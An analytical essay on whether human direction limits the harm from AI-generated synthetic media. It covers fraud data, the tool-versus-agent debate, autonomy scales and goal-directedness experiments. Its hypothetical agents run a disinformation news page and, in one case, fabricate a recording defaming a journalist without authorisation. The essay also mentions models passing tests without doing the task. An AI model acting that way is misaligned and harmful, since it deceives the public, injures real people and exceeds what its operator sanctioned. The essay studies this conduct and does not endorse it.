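# Human-directed AI and the threat from synthetic media

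## Synthetic media, generators and agents

Synthetic media is text, images, audio or video that artificial intelligence (AI) has generated or altered. Examples include a cloned voice on the telephone, an AI-written news article, and a real photograph to which someone has added a collapsed wall with an AI tool. A common reply to alarm about such material is that the danger is inherently limited, because AI systems produce it when a person asks for it and have no aims of their own.

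The definition is close to the one in *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, a brief that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, published a week before the November 2024 US presidential election. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, uses nearly the same wording. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators, interviewed people in industry, academia and government for *The Future of Synthetic Media* (2024). A few interviewees doubted that the definition should include text, because people experience text and pictures so differently, and others wanted it to take account of the maker's intent. But leaving text out would exclude the machine-written emails and chat scripts that fraudsters now send.

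"Deepfake" is a narrower term than "synthetic media". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, uses it to mean AI-made audio or visual content that shows people saying or doing things they never said or did, or events that did not happen. Plenty of synthetic media falls outside this definition. Film studios use it to cut production costs, and banks can test fraud-detection software on artificial customer records without exposing real ones.

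### The main harmful uses

The best figures available are for fraud by impersonation. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) collects reports from victims of online crime through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints for the year, with losses of $893 million. This was the first such count the bureau had published, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), which puts losses from all cyber-enabled crime at nearly $21 billion. AI-related fraud therefore made up a little over 4 percent of the total. Most of the AI-related losses, $632 million, came from investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

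Other schemes took less money but show the method more clearly. In a "distress" scam, scammers use a cloned voice to imitate a grandchild or friend in trouble. Victims reported losing over $5 million this way. Businesses lost over $30 million to schemes in which scammers use a chat generator to write an email in the chief executive's style, or a cloned voice to request a wire transfer. All these figures come from victims' complaints, so they exclude any fraud in which nobody noticed the AI and may include some in which the victim only suspected it. The FBI thinks the figures could be too low.

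Sexual images made without consent are harder to count, since many victims never report them. A person supplies ordinary photographs of someone, and the tool returns realistic explicit pictures or video. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, of whom 2.2 percent said that someone had made such images of them. Most "nudify" apps explicitly target women, and schools have reported pupils using them on classmates. The often-repeated figure that 96 percent of deepfake videos are pornographic dates from 2019, according to CSIS, so it is a poor guide to the current share. Unlike fraud, these images harm the person shown even when viewers know they are fake.

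Political deception has drawn more public attention than any other use of synthetic media. State-affiliated groups have circulated synthetic images and videos around elections in Europe and Taiwan as part of influence operations, organised and usually covert efforts to shift public opinion or behaviour. In Turkey's 2023 presidential race, a candidate withdrew after an allegedly AI-generated sex tape spread. It is much harder to establish whether such fakes change many votes than to show that they circulate.

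### One request, one photograph

Someone who wants the people of a town to believe that their power station is unsafe can ask an image tool for a press-style photograph of a fire at the station, seen from across the river at dusk. The picture appears a few seconds later.

The tool is a generator, a model that returns one piece of content for one request and then stops. A model is a computer program that has learned patterns from data and stores them in its parameters, a very large set of numbers. It computes an output from the request (or "prompt") and the parameters, a step engineers call inference. Some newer models write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer, which takes more time and computing power, but a single request still yields a single answer.

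Between requests the generator does nothing for its user. It doesn't monitor the local news, check whether the picture has spread or prepare a second one. Asking for more smoke is a new request. A chat service can seem to remember the conversation because, in the basic design, its software sends the earlier messages along with the new one. The person has to do everything else: choose a fire rather than a leak, judge whether the picture is convincing, write a caption, open an account, post the picture and answer people who can see that there is no fire.

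Most people use a model through a company's service, which adds other software to it. ChatGPT, for instance, adds a chat window and web access to OpenAI's models. Such a service can include a filter that blocks harmful requests or outputs, and the company can suspend an account. An open-weight model, by contrast, is one whose parameters anyone can download, run privately and alter ("weights" is another word for most of the parameters). A user who runs one on a private machine can remove the safeguards, and investigators have a harder time tracing the resulting content to its maker.

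Real cases resemble the imagined photograph. On 22 May 2023, a picture that seemed to show an explosion near the Pentagon spread across social media, and the US stock market briefly dipped. In December 2025, after a 3.3-magnitude earthquake in northwest England, a photograph circulated of what looked like major damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the track, learned of it at about 12.30am and halted trains while staff inspected the bridge. They found no damage and fully reopened the line at around 2am, LBC reported, but the picture had delayed 32 services, with knock-on effects as far north as Scotland. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) describes the image as only suspected to be AI-generated, and the law firm CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) describes its precise origin as unverified.

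### From a generator to an agent

Suppose the same person now wants a news page with new stories every day, all meant to move the town towards believing that the power station is unsafe. The person writes this down once, as a standing order, and would rather not write any of the stories. If the model that made the photograph also handles text, it can write them, but it stops after each answer, so it cannot carry out the order on its own. It needs three additions, all ordinary software.

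The first addition is a set of tools. A model only produces content, so a surrounding program has to turn that content into action. Temporal's *Basic agentic loop with Claude and tool calling*, a tutorial for programmers, describes a program that sends the model a request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a finished answer or the name of a tool with the details it needs. If the model names a tool, the program runs it. For the news page, the list might contain a web search, an image function, a "publish" function and one that fetches readers' comments. *Agents*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), highlights a distinction from a guide by Chip Huyen between tools that only retrieve information and tools that change something in the world. With search alone, the system could research the power station but could not publish anything about it.

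Then it needs memory. Since nothing carries over from one request to the next, the program saves notes to a file and includes them in later requests: which stories have already run, which ones readers shared, what the operator has ruled out. (The operator is the person or organisation that sets an AI system to work and gives it its task; here, it is whoever wrote the standing order.)

The last part is the loop. After running a tool, the program sends the result back to the model in a new request and runs any tool the model calls next. This repeats until the model answers without calling a tool or the program reaches a preset limit. As before, each pass consists of a request going in and content coming out, but a program now issues the requests that a person used to type.

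The fake news page might run like this one morning while its operator sleeps. At seven, a timer starts the program, which sends the model the standing order, the notes and the list of tools. The model outputs a search for news about the station. The results include a notice of planned maintenance, and the model then outputs an article claiming that the shutdown followed a fire, along with a call to the image function for a picture of the flames. The program makes the picture and publishes both. An hour later, it fetches the comments, where a reader says she drove past and saw nothing. The model outputs a reply to her, with a second picture from another angle. The program saves a line to the notes and stops until the timer fires again.

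This arrangement is an agent, a model run in a loop with tools so that it can take many actions in pursuit of a task. Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic defined agents more briefly as "models using tools in a loop" at a workshop that Willison (2025) attended. In *Building effective agents*, a note on an Anthropic guide with the same title, Willison complains that most people who use the term assume everyone else shares their definition. An older usage covers anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, including a thermostat. People still dispute whether a modern agent is more than an elaborate tool.

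Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024) distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in advance. A workflow could run the fake news page with a script that requests a headline every morning, then an article, then a picture, and posts the result. Readers might not notice the difference for weeks, but the script could respond to the woman who drove past only if its programmer had planned for her. In an agent, the model's output determines the next step, so the system can respond to events that nobody planned for.

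Schluntz and Zhang describe agents that begin with a command from a person or a conversation with one, may pause to ask for guidance, and often stop when the task is complete. Developers also commonly cap the number of steps. Unlike fixing a software bug, running a news page has no point of completion. The agent runs until the operator switches it off, a preset limit stops it or somebody else shuts it down. The operator decides at the outset whether a person must approve each post.

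| Part of the job | Request for one photograph | Standing order for a news page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing what the town should believe | Person | Person |
| Choosing the day's story | Person | Agent |
| Making the picture | Generator | Agent, through its image tool |
| Writing the words | Person | Agent |
| Publishing | Person | Agent |
| Answering readers | Person | Agent |

### The argument from human direction

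The view that human direction keeps synthetic media in check has some support in how official bodies describe the problem. The FBI introduces AI as a tool like most other technology, open to helpful and criminal uses alike. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places fake content and the crimes committed with it under malicious use. As Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* explains, that category is for cases where someone intentionally uses AI to cause harm, and malfunctions have a category of their own. Neither document draws the conclusion that the threat is therefore small. To reach it takes a longer argument, which runs as follows:

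(1) Current AI systems act only for goals that people assign.

(2) Harmful synthetic media therefore needs a person with a motive.

(3) That need keeps the amount and the effect of harmful media within bounds.

(4) So the threat is limited while (1) holds.

Premise (2) is meant to follow from (1). If no system has ends of its own, then somebody must have wanted the town to see the picture of the burning power station. Premise (3) is a separate empirical claim. A defender would support it by pointing out that people with such motives are fairly few, that they have limited time and skill, and that the law can find and deter them. The conclusion applies only to systems that do not set goals for themselves.

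Premise (1) can be read as a claim about goals or a claim about work. On the first reading, every goal a system pursues either comes from a person or serves a goal that does. On the second, systems do only what a person has told them to do, one piece at a time. Both readings are true of the single photograph, because the person chose the purpose and asked for that specific picture. Only the first is true of the news page. The operator chose what the town should believe, but nobody asked for the story about the maintenance shutdown, the second picture or the reply to the woman who drove past.

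## What it means for a system to direct itself

### Tools and agents

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people across most intellectual work. He objected, among other things, that the institute seemed to neglect the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this objection in full.

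Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The software scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and get another. He thought it was a category error to describe such a program as wanting anything, and he saw no reason to expect it to trick its user.

In Karnofsky's description, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent carries out the action. In most software, a programmer can separate the calculation from what follows it, and so can choose which kind to build. IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but it could instead have listed its best answers with their scores. Karnofsky expected that AGI could work this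 way too, and that a tool version would be extremely useful and far safer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied a month later. *Tool AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where both men posted, summarises his reply as a list of ways in which a tool would be about as hard to specify and make safe as an agent. One difficulty was checking the advice. If a system recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm this by reading the sequence, so people who follow the advice have to trust the prediction.

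Yudkowsky also pointed out that a report affects its reader. He borrowed a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The system answers that death is near and unavoidable, the patient despairs and dies by suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. A program that picks its answers by their predicted results could pick that one, and all it would have done is display some text. Nor did he accept that software normally waits for approval. Cars apply stability control without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders faster than anyone could review them. (The essayist Gwern later argued that tools would tend to become agents anyway, because agents are worth more.)

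A report's effect on its reader matters a good deal for synthetic media, which is often made solely to change what people believe. Karnofsky's safeguard is a person who looks at the plan before it is carried out. On the fake news page, the plan and the action are the same words. The program could show the story about the maintenance shutdown to its operator or pass it to the "publish" function, and a programmer could switch between the two by changing a line of code.

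One reader of the exchange asked how people would describe the difference between a tool and an agent without using those words. The reader suggested that an agent might have its own goals while a tool has somebody else's, but asked how a machine ordered to reach a goal would then differ internally from one programmed with the same goal. Another reader replied that a tool reports its plan while an agent acts on it, regardless of whose goal the plan serves.

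That reply is correct in Karnofsky's account of the two instruction sets. But people also use "agent" to mean something with its own goals. LessWrong defines tool AI by contrast with an agent that has "its own action and goal-seeking behavior", which combines carrying out a plan with having a goal.

### Harari and Margaryan

A more recent disagreement has the same ambiguity. The historian Yuval Noah Harari said on *The Daily Show* that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". He called it the first technology that can make decisions and invent ideas by itself, and warned that it could take power away from people. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025), a professor at Copenhagen Business School, quotes Harari and rejects his view.

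Harari's claim is most convincing as a comparison with older media technology. The agent behind the fake news page chose its own stories and replies while its operator slept, which a printing press could not do. If software makes enough of these choices, people could lose much of their influence over what the public reads, even if every system is still following somebody's order.

Margaryan starts from a humanist account of agency, in which an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and can reflect on itself. She argues that machines currently can't do these things, so calling them agents misdescribes them and hides who has the power. Citing the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, she writes that the agency people seem to hand over to machines goes to those who design and control them. On this view, a town frightened by false stories about its power station should look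 for whoever wrote the standing order, and calling the software an agent makes that person easier to overlook.

Harari and Margaryan can both be right about the news page. The software made the kind of choices Harari has in mind, and none of them required the self-reflection that Margaryan requires of an agent. But her position is partly a recommendation, since she holds that AI *should* stay under human control and serve human purposes. A system could fail to do either without acquiring a mind. If software pursued an end nobody had given it, the damage would be the same whether or not the software met a humanist standard of agency.

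She also quotes the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider, who in 1960 imagined people setting the goals and computers doing the routine work under human control. This division of labour is more useful here than the choice between "tool" and "agent", because it allows separate questions about the goals and the work.

### Four questions about autonomy

People who call a system "autonomous" may be answering any of four questions:

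- **Who chose the goal?** On the fake news page it was the operator.
- **Who starts the activity?** A timer does, which the operator set once.
- **Who chooses the means?** The agent chooses the stories, the pictures and the replies.
- **Who can stop it?** The operator can, and so can the company hosting the website and any company that supplies the model as a service.

The answers can vary independently. If an operator wrote every story in advance and left only the timing to software, a machine would start the activity, but a person would choose the means. If an operator lost the password to a rented server, they might be unable to stop the page, but it would still serve the goal they gave it.

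Execution autonomy is how much of a task a system plans and carries out without a person approving or correcting the steps. It depends mainly on who chooses how to do the task, and it is greater if the system can also start work without being asked. An operator can raise or lower it by changing which steps need approval.

Whether a system directs itself depends only on who chose its goal. A system working toward a goal that a person assigned is human-directed, however long it works alone. To be self-directed, it must pursue a goal that no person assigned and that isn't merely a means to an assigned one. The second condition is needed because agents adopt subgoals all the time. Nobody told the news agent to win over the woman who drove past the station, but doing so served the operator's order to frighten the town. If the operator cancelled that order and the agent kept looking for new ways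 to reach her, it would be directing itself, because winning her over would no longer serve anything the operator had assigned.

A malfunction doesn't make a system self-directed. A program that gets stuck and posts the same picture 400 times isn't pursuing a goal, since it would keep posting even if none of the copies appeared.

Training raises a harder problem, since a model's behaviour depends on what it learned as well as on what its operator wrote. A goal that a developer deliberately trained into a model came from a person, so it is reasonable to count it as assigned. But training can also produce goals by accident, and no person gave the system those goals, even though people built it and ran the training.

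Calling a system self-directed or human-directed doesn't specify who can stop it. A self-directed system on a laptop with its owner sitting beside it may be less dangerous than a human-directed one on a server that nobody can find.

### Published scales of autonomy

Engineers were grading autonomy long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. The best-known descendant is probably the scale of driving levels from SAE, the automotive engineers' society, which runs from a car the driver controls entirely to one that never needs a driver.

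For AI agents, the *TrustX* framework adopts a newer scale. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement, and they name five levels after the part the user plays. Applied to the fake news page, the levels would look like this:

| Level | User's role | How the fake news page would run |
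| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The person plans and writes the stories, and calls on the agent for a picture or a headline |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two divide the stories between them, and the person can take over the agent's share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and writes, and asks the person which rumours are likely to work in the town |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone unless it needs a password or a signature for a risky post |
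| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the person can only read the logs or switch it off |

(The level 1 "operator" is a user who drives the work by hand, which is narrower than the usual sense of someone who sets a system to work.)

The person has the same goal in every row. Even at level 5, a user makes the initial request. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this user may be an AI system, as when a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialist agent. Finding out whether a person chose the goal in a long chain of agents therefore requires tracing the requests back to the first one.

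Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from ability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and an agent that can only do arithmetic has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background. They propose to measure an agent's level of autonomy by giving it tasks with no help, then adding approvals, advice and finally closer collaboration until it succeeds often enough. This would show the least human involvement the agent needs. The measure would be useful for a propaganda agent because that minimum determines how much of the operator's time each campaign takes, but it covers only how the campaign is carried out.

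Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the driving scale instead. Their levels of autonomy run from A.0, where a system can act only as dictated by its principal (whoever directs it, usually a person), to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight or control. They rate ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3 and a Waymo driverless car at A.4. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and newer agents might well rate higher.

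Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade three other properties separately, one of which is goal complexity. Most of that scale measures how well a system can break a large goal into parts and balance them. Only a system at the top level, GC.5, can "generate its own goal structures in an unbounded way" and interpret underspecified objectives. They put none of their example systems at that level.

I think the top level combines abilities that should be separate. Working out what a vague order requires is an ordinary part of following it, but inventing a goal is not. A goal that nobody assigned can also be simple. A program whose only goal was to keep itself running would be self-directed at a low level of the scale if nobody had assigned it that goal.

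Definitions of "agent" differ on whose goals the system pursues. Among the seven that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect, Franklin and Graesser (1997) describe a system acting "in pursuit of its own agenda", while Wooldridge (1999) describes systems that act to meet their design objectives. Russell and Norvig's textbook, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), uses "autonomy" in another sense, in which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives and learns. A news agent that learned from readers' comments which stories frightened them would gain autonomy in this sense even if its goal stayed the same.

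Few scales treat the start of an activity separately. An exception is the five-level scale in *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026), which lists who initiates a task separately from who breaks it down and who executes it.

General statements about "autonomous AI" can be hard to assess because the term has so many meanings. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. This claim is easier to defend for A.5, which covers all tasks, than for Feng and colleagues' level 5. A news agent that runs with no approvals and no control except an off-switch is already very close to level 5.

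### Measuring goal-directedness

An autonomy scale describes an arrangement between a person and a system. Other researchers have tried to establish whether a system is pursuing a goal at all. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose only 75 percent of the time and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90 percent of the time and in the left-hand one otherwise. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gets it 30 percent of the time. If an experimenter reverses the odds on the cheese and the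 mouse has a chance to learn of the change, it should start going left. A rock that blocks a pipe also produces a definite result, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so they do not count it as an agent.

The same experiment would work on the fake news page. Suppose readers stopped sharing stories about fires and started sharing stories about leaks. An agent that read the comments would probably switch to leaks, while a script that requested a fire story every morning would keep doing so.

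A thermostat on its own fails the test, because if someone converted the heater into a cooler, it would still switch it on in a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They conclude more generally that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. This is one of the few places in the technical work where the origin of a goal comes up, and it shows that whether something counts as an agent can depend on where one draws the boundary of the system.

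For large language models (the text-producing models behind chat services and most current agents), the main difficulty is telling a lack of effort from a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

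GD = (actual result − random result) / (full-use result − random result)

The random result is what a model would get by choosing its actions at random. The full-use result is the best expected result for a model with the same abilities that uses them fully. A score of 1 means full goal-directedness, and 0 means no better than chance. A weak model that uses its abilities fully can therefore score higher than a strong model that does not.

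To find the full-use result, the researchers tested the abilities separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure a block as often as it liked, though every reading contained some random error. The researchers first asked the model only for the height of a block and recorded its errors. They then simulated which tower a model with errors of that size would build if it took the same care over every block. A tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres. If the simulated tower averaged 18 centimetres and the model's own towers averaged 17, the score would be (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

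Other tasks required the model to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height and, in some versions, to build them. To make building harder, the researchers replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, 30 times on each task and subtask with three, four and five blocks.

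Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, even with at most five blocks. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat. Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025 and left out most "thinking" models, which tended to invent the environment's replies, so the scores are weak evidence about agents in 2026. The method is still useful because it separates how hard a system works towards a goal from how good it is at the work.

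A high score does not show where the goal came from. Everitt and colleagues instructed a model to build a tall tower and measured how fully it used its abilities to do so. They could compute the same score for a system that had come up with this goal itself, as long as they knew that the goal was a tall tower. Kenton and colleagues' test has the same limit. It can show that the mouse is after the cheese, but a mouse that somebody had trained to want cheese might behave identically in the experiment.

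Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that a system with some other goal might behave well for as long as that was useful to it. Looking inside the model helps with this problem. They had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B move through simple mazes to a goal square, and trained separate programs to read its internal activity. These programs could recover a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the model and the goal. But the goal in the map was the one the researchers had put in the prompt. To learn whether a person assigned a goal, an investigator needs the system's history, which means its instructions, logs and, if possible, training.

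The maze experiments by Arghal and colleagues also gave a small example of the difference between a subgoal and an end that nobody assigned. In one maze, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which now served no purpose. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards it. I would hesitate to call this self-direction, because the model reached the goal in 98.9 percent of those runs, and a habit of drifting towards things that are usually useful would explain the detours. A stronger case would need a system that kept pursuing the key when it became harder to reach and found new ways around obstacles.

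### Five hard cases

| Case | Who chose the goal? | Who starts it? | Who chooses the means? | Who can stop it? | Execution autonomy | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | Householder | Thermostat, when the room cools | Designer | Householder | Very low | Human |
| Scheduled posting script | Its owner | Timer | Programmer | Its owner | Very low | Human |
| Self-driving taxi | Passenger and taxi company | Passenger | Car | Passenger or company | High | Human |
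| Agent told only to "grow this account" | Account owner, in vague terms | Owner at first, then the agent | Agent | Owner or platform | High | Human |
| Agent that adopts a harmful subgoal | Operator, though the agent chose the subgoal | Operator at first, then the agent | Agent | Operator, on noticing | High | Human, while the subgoal serves the assigned goal |

The thermostat doesn't plan anything, though it can look autonomous because it may run all winter without anyone touching it. The posting script doesn't plan either. If the power station closed permanently, the script would keep posting reports of fires there until its owner turned it off.

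A self-driving taxi chooses its route, its speed and when to change lanes, even if the passenger isn't watching. When it detours around a flooded road, it is still serving the passenger's goal. To count as self-directed, it would have to do something like head for a place nobody had requested and find another way there whenever the company blocked the road.

"Grow this account" is a harder case because the instruction leaves more open. Suppose the agent tries recipes, football and local news, then finds that false, frightening stories about the town's power station bring in the most followers, so it produces nothing else. The account owner never mentioned the power station and may have no opinion about it. The agent has no goal of its own either, since it writes the stories to follow the order to grow the account. The town gets a disinformation campaign even though no person or machine set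 out to make residents distrust the station.

Premise (2) of the argument from human direction was that harmful synthetic media needs a person with a motive. The account owner has one, which is to gain followers. But a defender of premise (3) relies on fairly few people having the relevant motives, and a great many people want followers. Premise (1) is true of this agent, but that gives the town very little protection.

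Suppose a local journalist keeps correcting the stories and followers begin to leave. The agent makes a fake recording in which she admits to taking bribes. It adopted the subgoal of discrediting her because that helps the account grow, so the agent is still human-directed. This would be true even if the owner had forbidden attacks on real people, although the recording would then be an unsanctioned action, meaning one the operator did not authorise. Everitt and colleagues observe that an AI system must be excessively goal-directed to use unethical or unsafe means towards a longer-term goal. A less persistent agent might have accepted the loss of followers.

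Agents have adopted harmful subgoals in real cases, and investigators who study them have to decide whether the subgoal still depended on the order the agent was given. In the journalist's case, the best evidence would come from having the owner tell the agent to stop growing the account. If the attacks then ended, they had been a means to growth. If the agent kept devising new ones, the owner's original instruction would no longer explain them.

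## Why current systems act on instruction, and how long they work alone

All five systems in the table of hard cases served a goal that a person had given them, but nothing in the design of an agent requires this. The loop that runs the fake news page would run just as well for a goal that nobody had assigned. Where premise (1) of the argument from human direction holds, the reason is how developers train models and companies sell them. Some of these causes would be much easier to remove than others.

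### Causes of human direction

Developers begin by training a language model to predict text. They give it a passage, compare its guess at the next word with the actual one, and adjust the parameters slightly so that the actual word would have scored higher. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can continue a text, such as by writing the second half of a recipe when given the first. The scoring ends when training ends, so the finished model has no score to raise while it runs, and it loses nothing if nobody sends it a request.

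A program with no aim of its own can still write as someone who has one, because its training text is full of people who plot and campaign. Gwern writes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the danger of hidden drives in a tool-like system seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an OpenAI text predictor, proved so good at imitating agents. But the imitation depends on the prompt, and a different prompt produces a different character.

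A raw text predictor also makes a poor product. If someone asks it for a caption, it may produce three more requests for captions, because its training text also contains many lists of requests. Companies therefore train it further. Typically, people write good answers to sample requests, then compare pairs of the model's answers. The developer adjusts the model's parameters towards the kind of answer people prefer, which is usually one that does what they asked.

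Developers can reward caution in the same way. Anthropic trains its Claude models to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent of cases). The researchers caution that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

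This training gives the model a strong tendency to follow instructions, but the software doesn't enforce obedience as a rule. Anyone with an open-weight model can retrain it to weaken this tendency. A propagandist would have little reason to do so, because the tendency makes the model useful to him. He might want to remove its refusals, but he would still want it to write the story he asked for.

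Product design is another reason current systems act on instruction. A chat window does nothing until somebody types. Claude Code can edit files and run commands, but on its default settings the user has to approve each action. These restraints are part of the program around the model, so the programmer of the fake news page could leave them out.

Companies also have to answer for what their systems do. If a firm's agent pays the wrong supplier or libels a customer, the injured party will pursue the firm, so the firm has good reason to have an employee see the payment or letter first. Gwern, who expects agents to replace tools, lists legal regulation and the fear of rare disasters among the things that may slow the change. But this pressure works only on people with a reputation and assets to lose, and someone who runs a fake news page from a rented server under a false identity doesn't have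 them.

### The pull towards agents

Gwern's economic argument starts from the delay that a person adds. Suppose a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a process takes, and the machine's share of the work becomes *k* times faster. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

However large *k* becomes, S can't exceed 1/*h*. In Gwern's example, a person overseeing a high-frequency trading program accounts for half the delay in its decisions, so the program can never run more than twice as fast as it does now.

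The same arithmetic applies to the fake news page. If the agent takes six minutes to produce a story and the operator takes six minutes to approve it, the page can publish five stories an hour. A model ten times as fast raises this only to about nine. Without the approval step, the faster model can publish a hundred. Approval therefore reduces output by five stories an hour with the slower model and by about 91 with the faster one.

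People may also stop adding much as the machine improves. Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", where people play with computer help. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. A person who reviews the output of a much stronger system can end up approving whatever it proposes, and Gwern sees signs of this among the pilots who oversee American military drones.

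The essay also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to spend on a hard question, while a tool has to work with what it receives. Gwern compares this to a medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear, which may need only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial needs. The essay includes a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always refrain from every action except answering, which makes it a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when action doesn't help.

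The argument that agents will be more capable than tools doesn't establish that the gap is large. If most of a model's ability continues to come from predicting a fixed body of text, developers can add an agent's skills afterwards with comparatively little training, and a tool built from the same model would be nearly as capable. The economic argument is stronger, since it depends only on customers being impatient. But those customers want systems that serve their own ends. Gwern writes that people want to be at their destination, not to get good advice about a route. A car that chose a different destination would sell badly. Competition therefore pushes companies to remove approvals, but gives them no similar reason to build systems that choose their own goals.

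Reinforcement learning also encourages models to persist. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the actions in successful attempts more likely. Because a test at the end of a long programming task scores only the result, this training favours a model that tries another way when its first attempt fails. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, links the recent speed of progress to the growing share of computing power that companies spend on reinforcement learning, and predicts slower progress once that share is already large. A person still writes the goal of each exercise, but the model is rewarded for passing the test, which it can sometimes do without doing the task.

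Standing instructions let an agent start work without a new request. Anthropic's researchers grouped similar actions by agents that its customers had built and had Claude rate each group's autonomy from 1 to 10. One group, with an average of 8.0, monitored the health of computer systems during "heartbeat checks", in which software starts the agent at intervals to see whether anything needs attention. The timer on the fake news page works the same way. Other groups traded cryptocurrency (7.7), sent meeting reminders (7.6) or watched an inbox for urgent messages (7.5). In every case, somebody had told the agent beforehand what to look for.

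### What models can do alone

The best-known measure of unaided work comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50 percent time horizon", the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon has a roughly even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

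To find it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, with broadly the same instructions and tools as the agents. They have about five years' experience on average. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each model as an agent, six times per task, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

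p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *H* is the 50 percent horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is one half. An 80 percent horizon is the length at which *p* is 0.8, which works out at H × (1/4)^(1/b). If *b* were 1, a model with a 50 percent horizon of four hours would have an 80 percent horizon of one hour.

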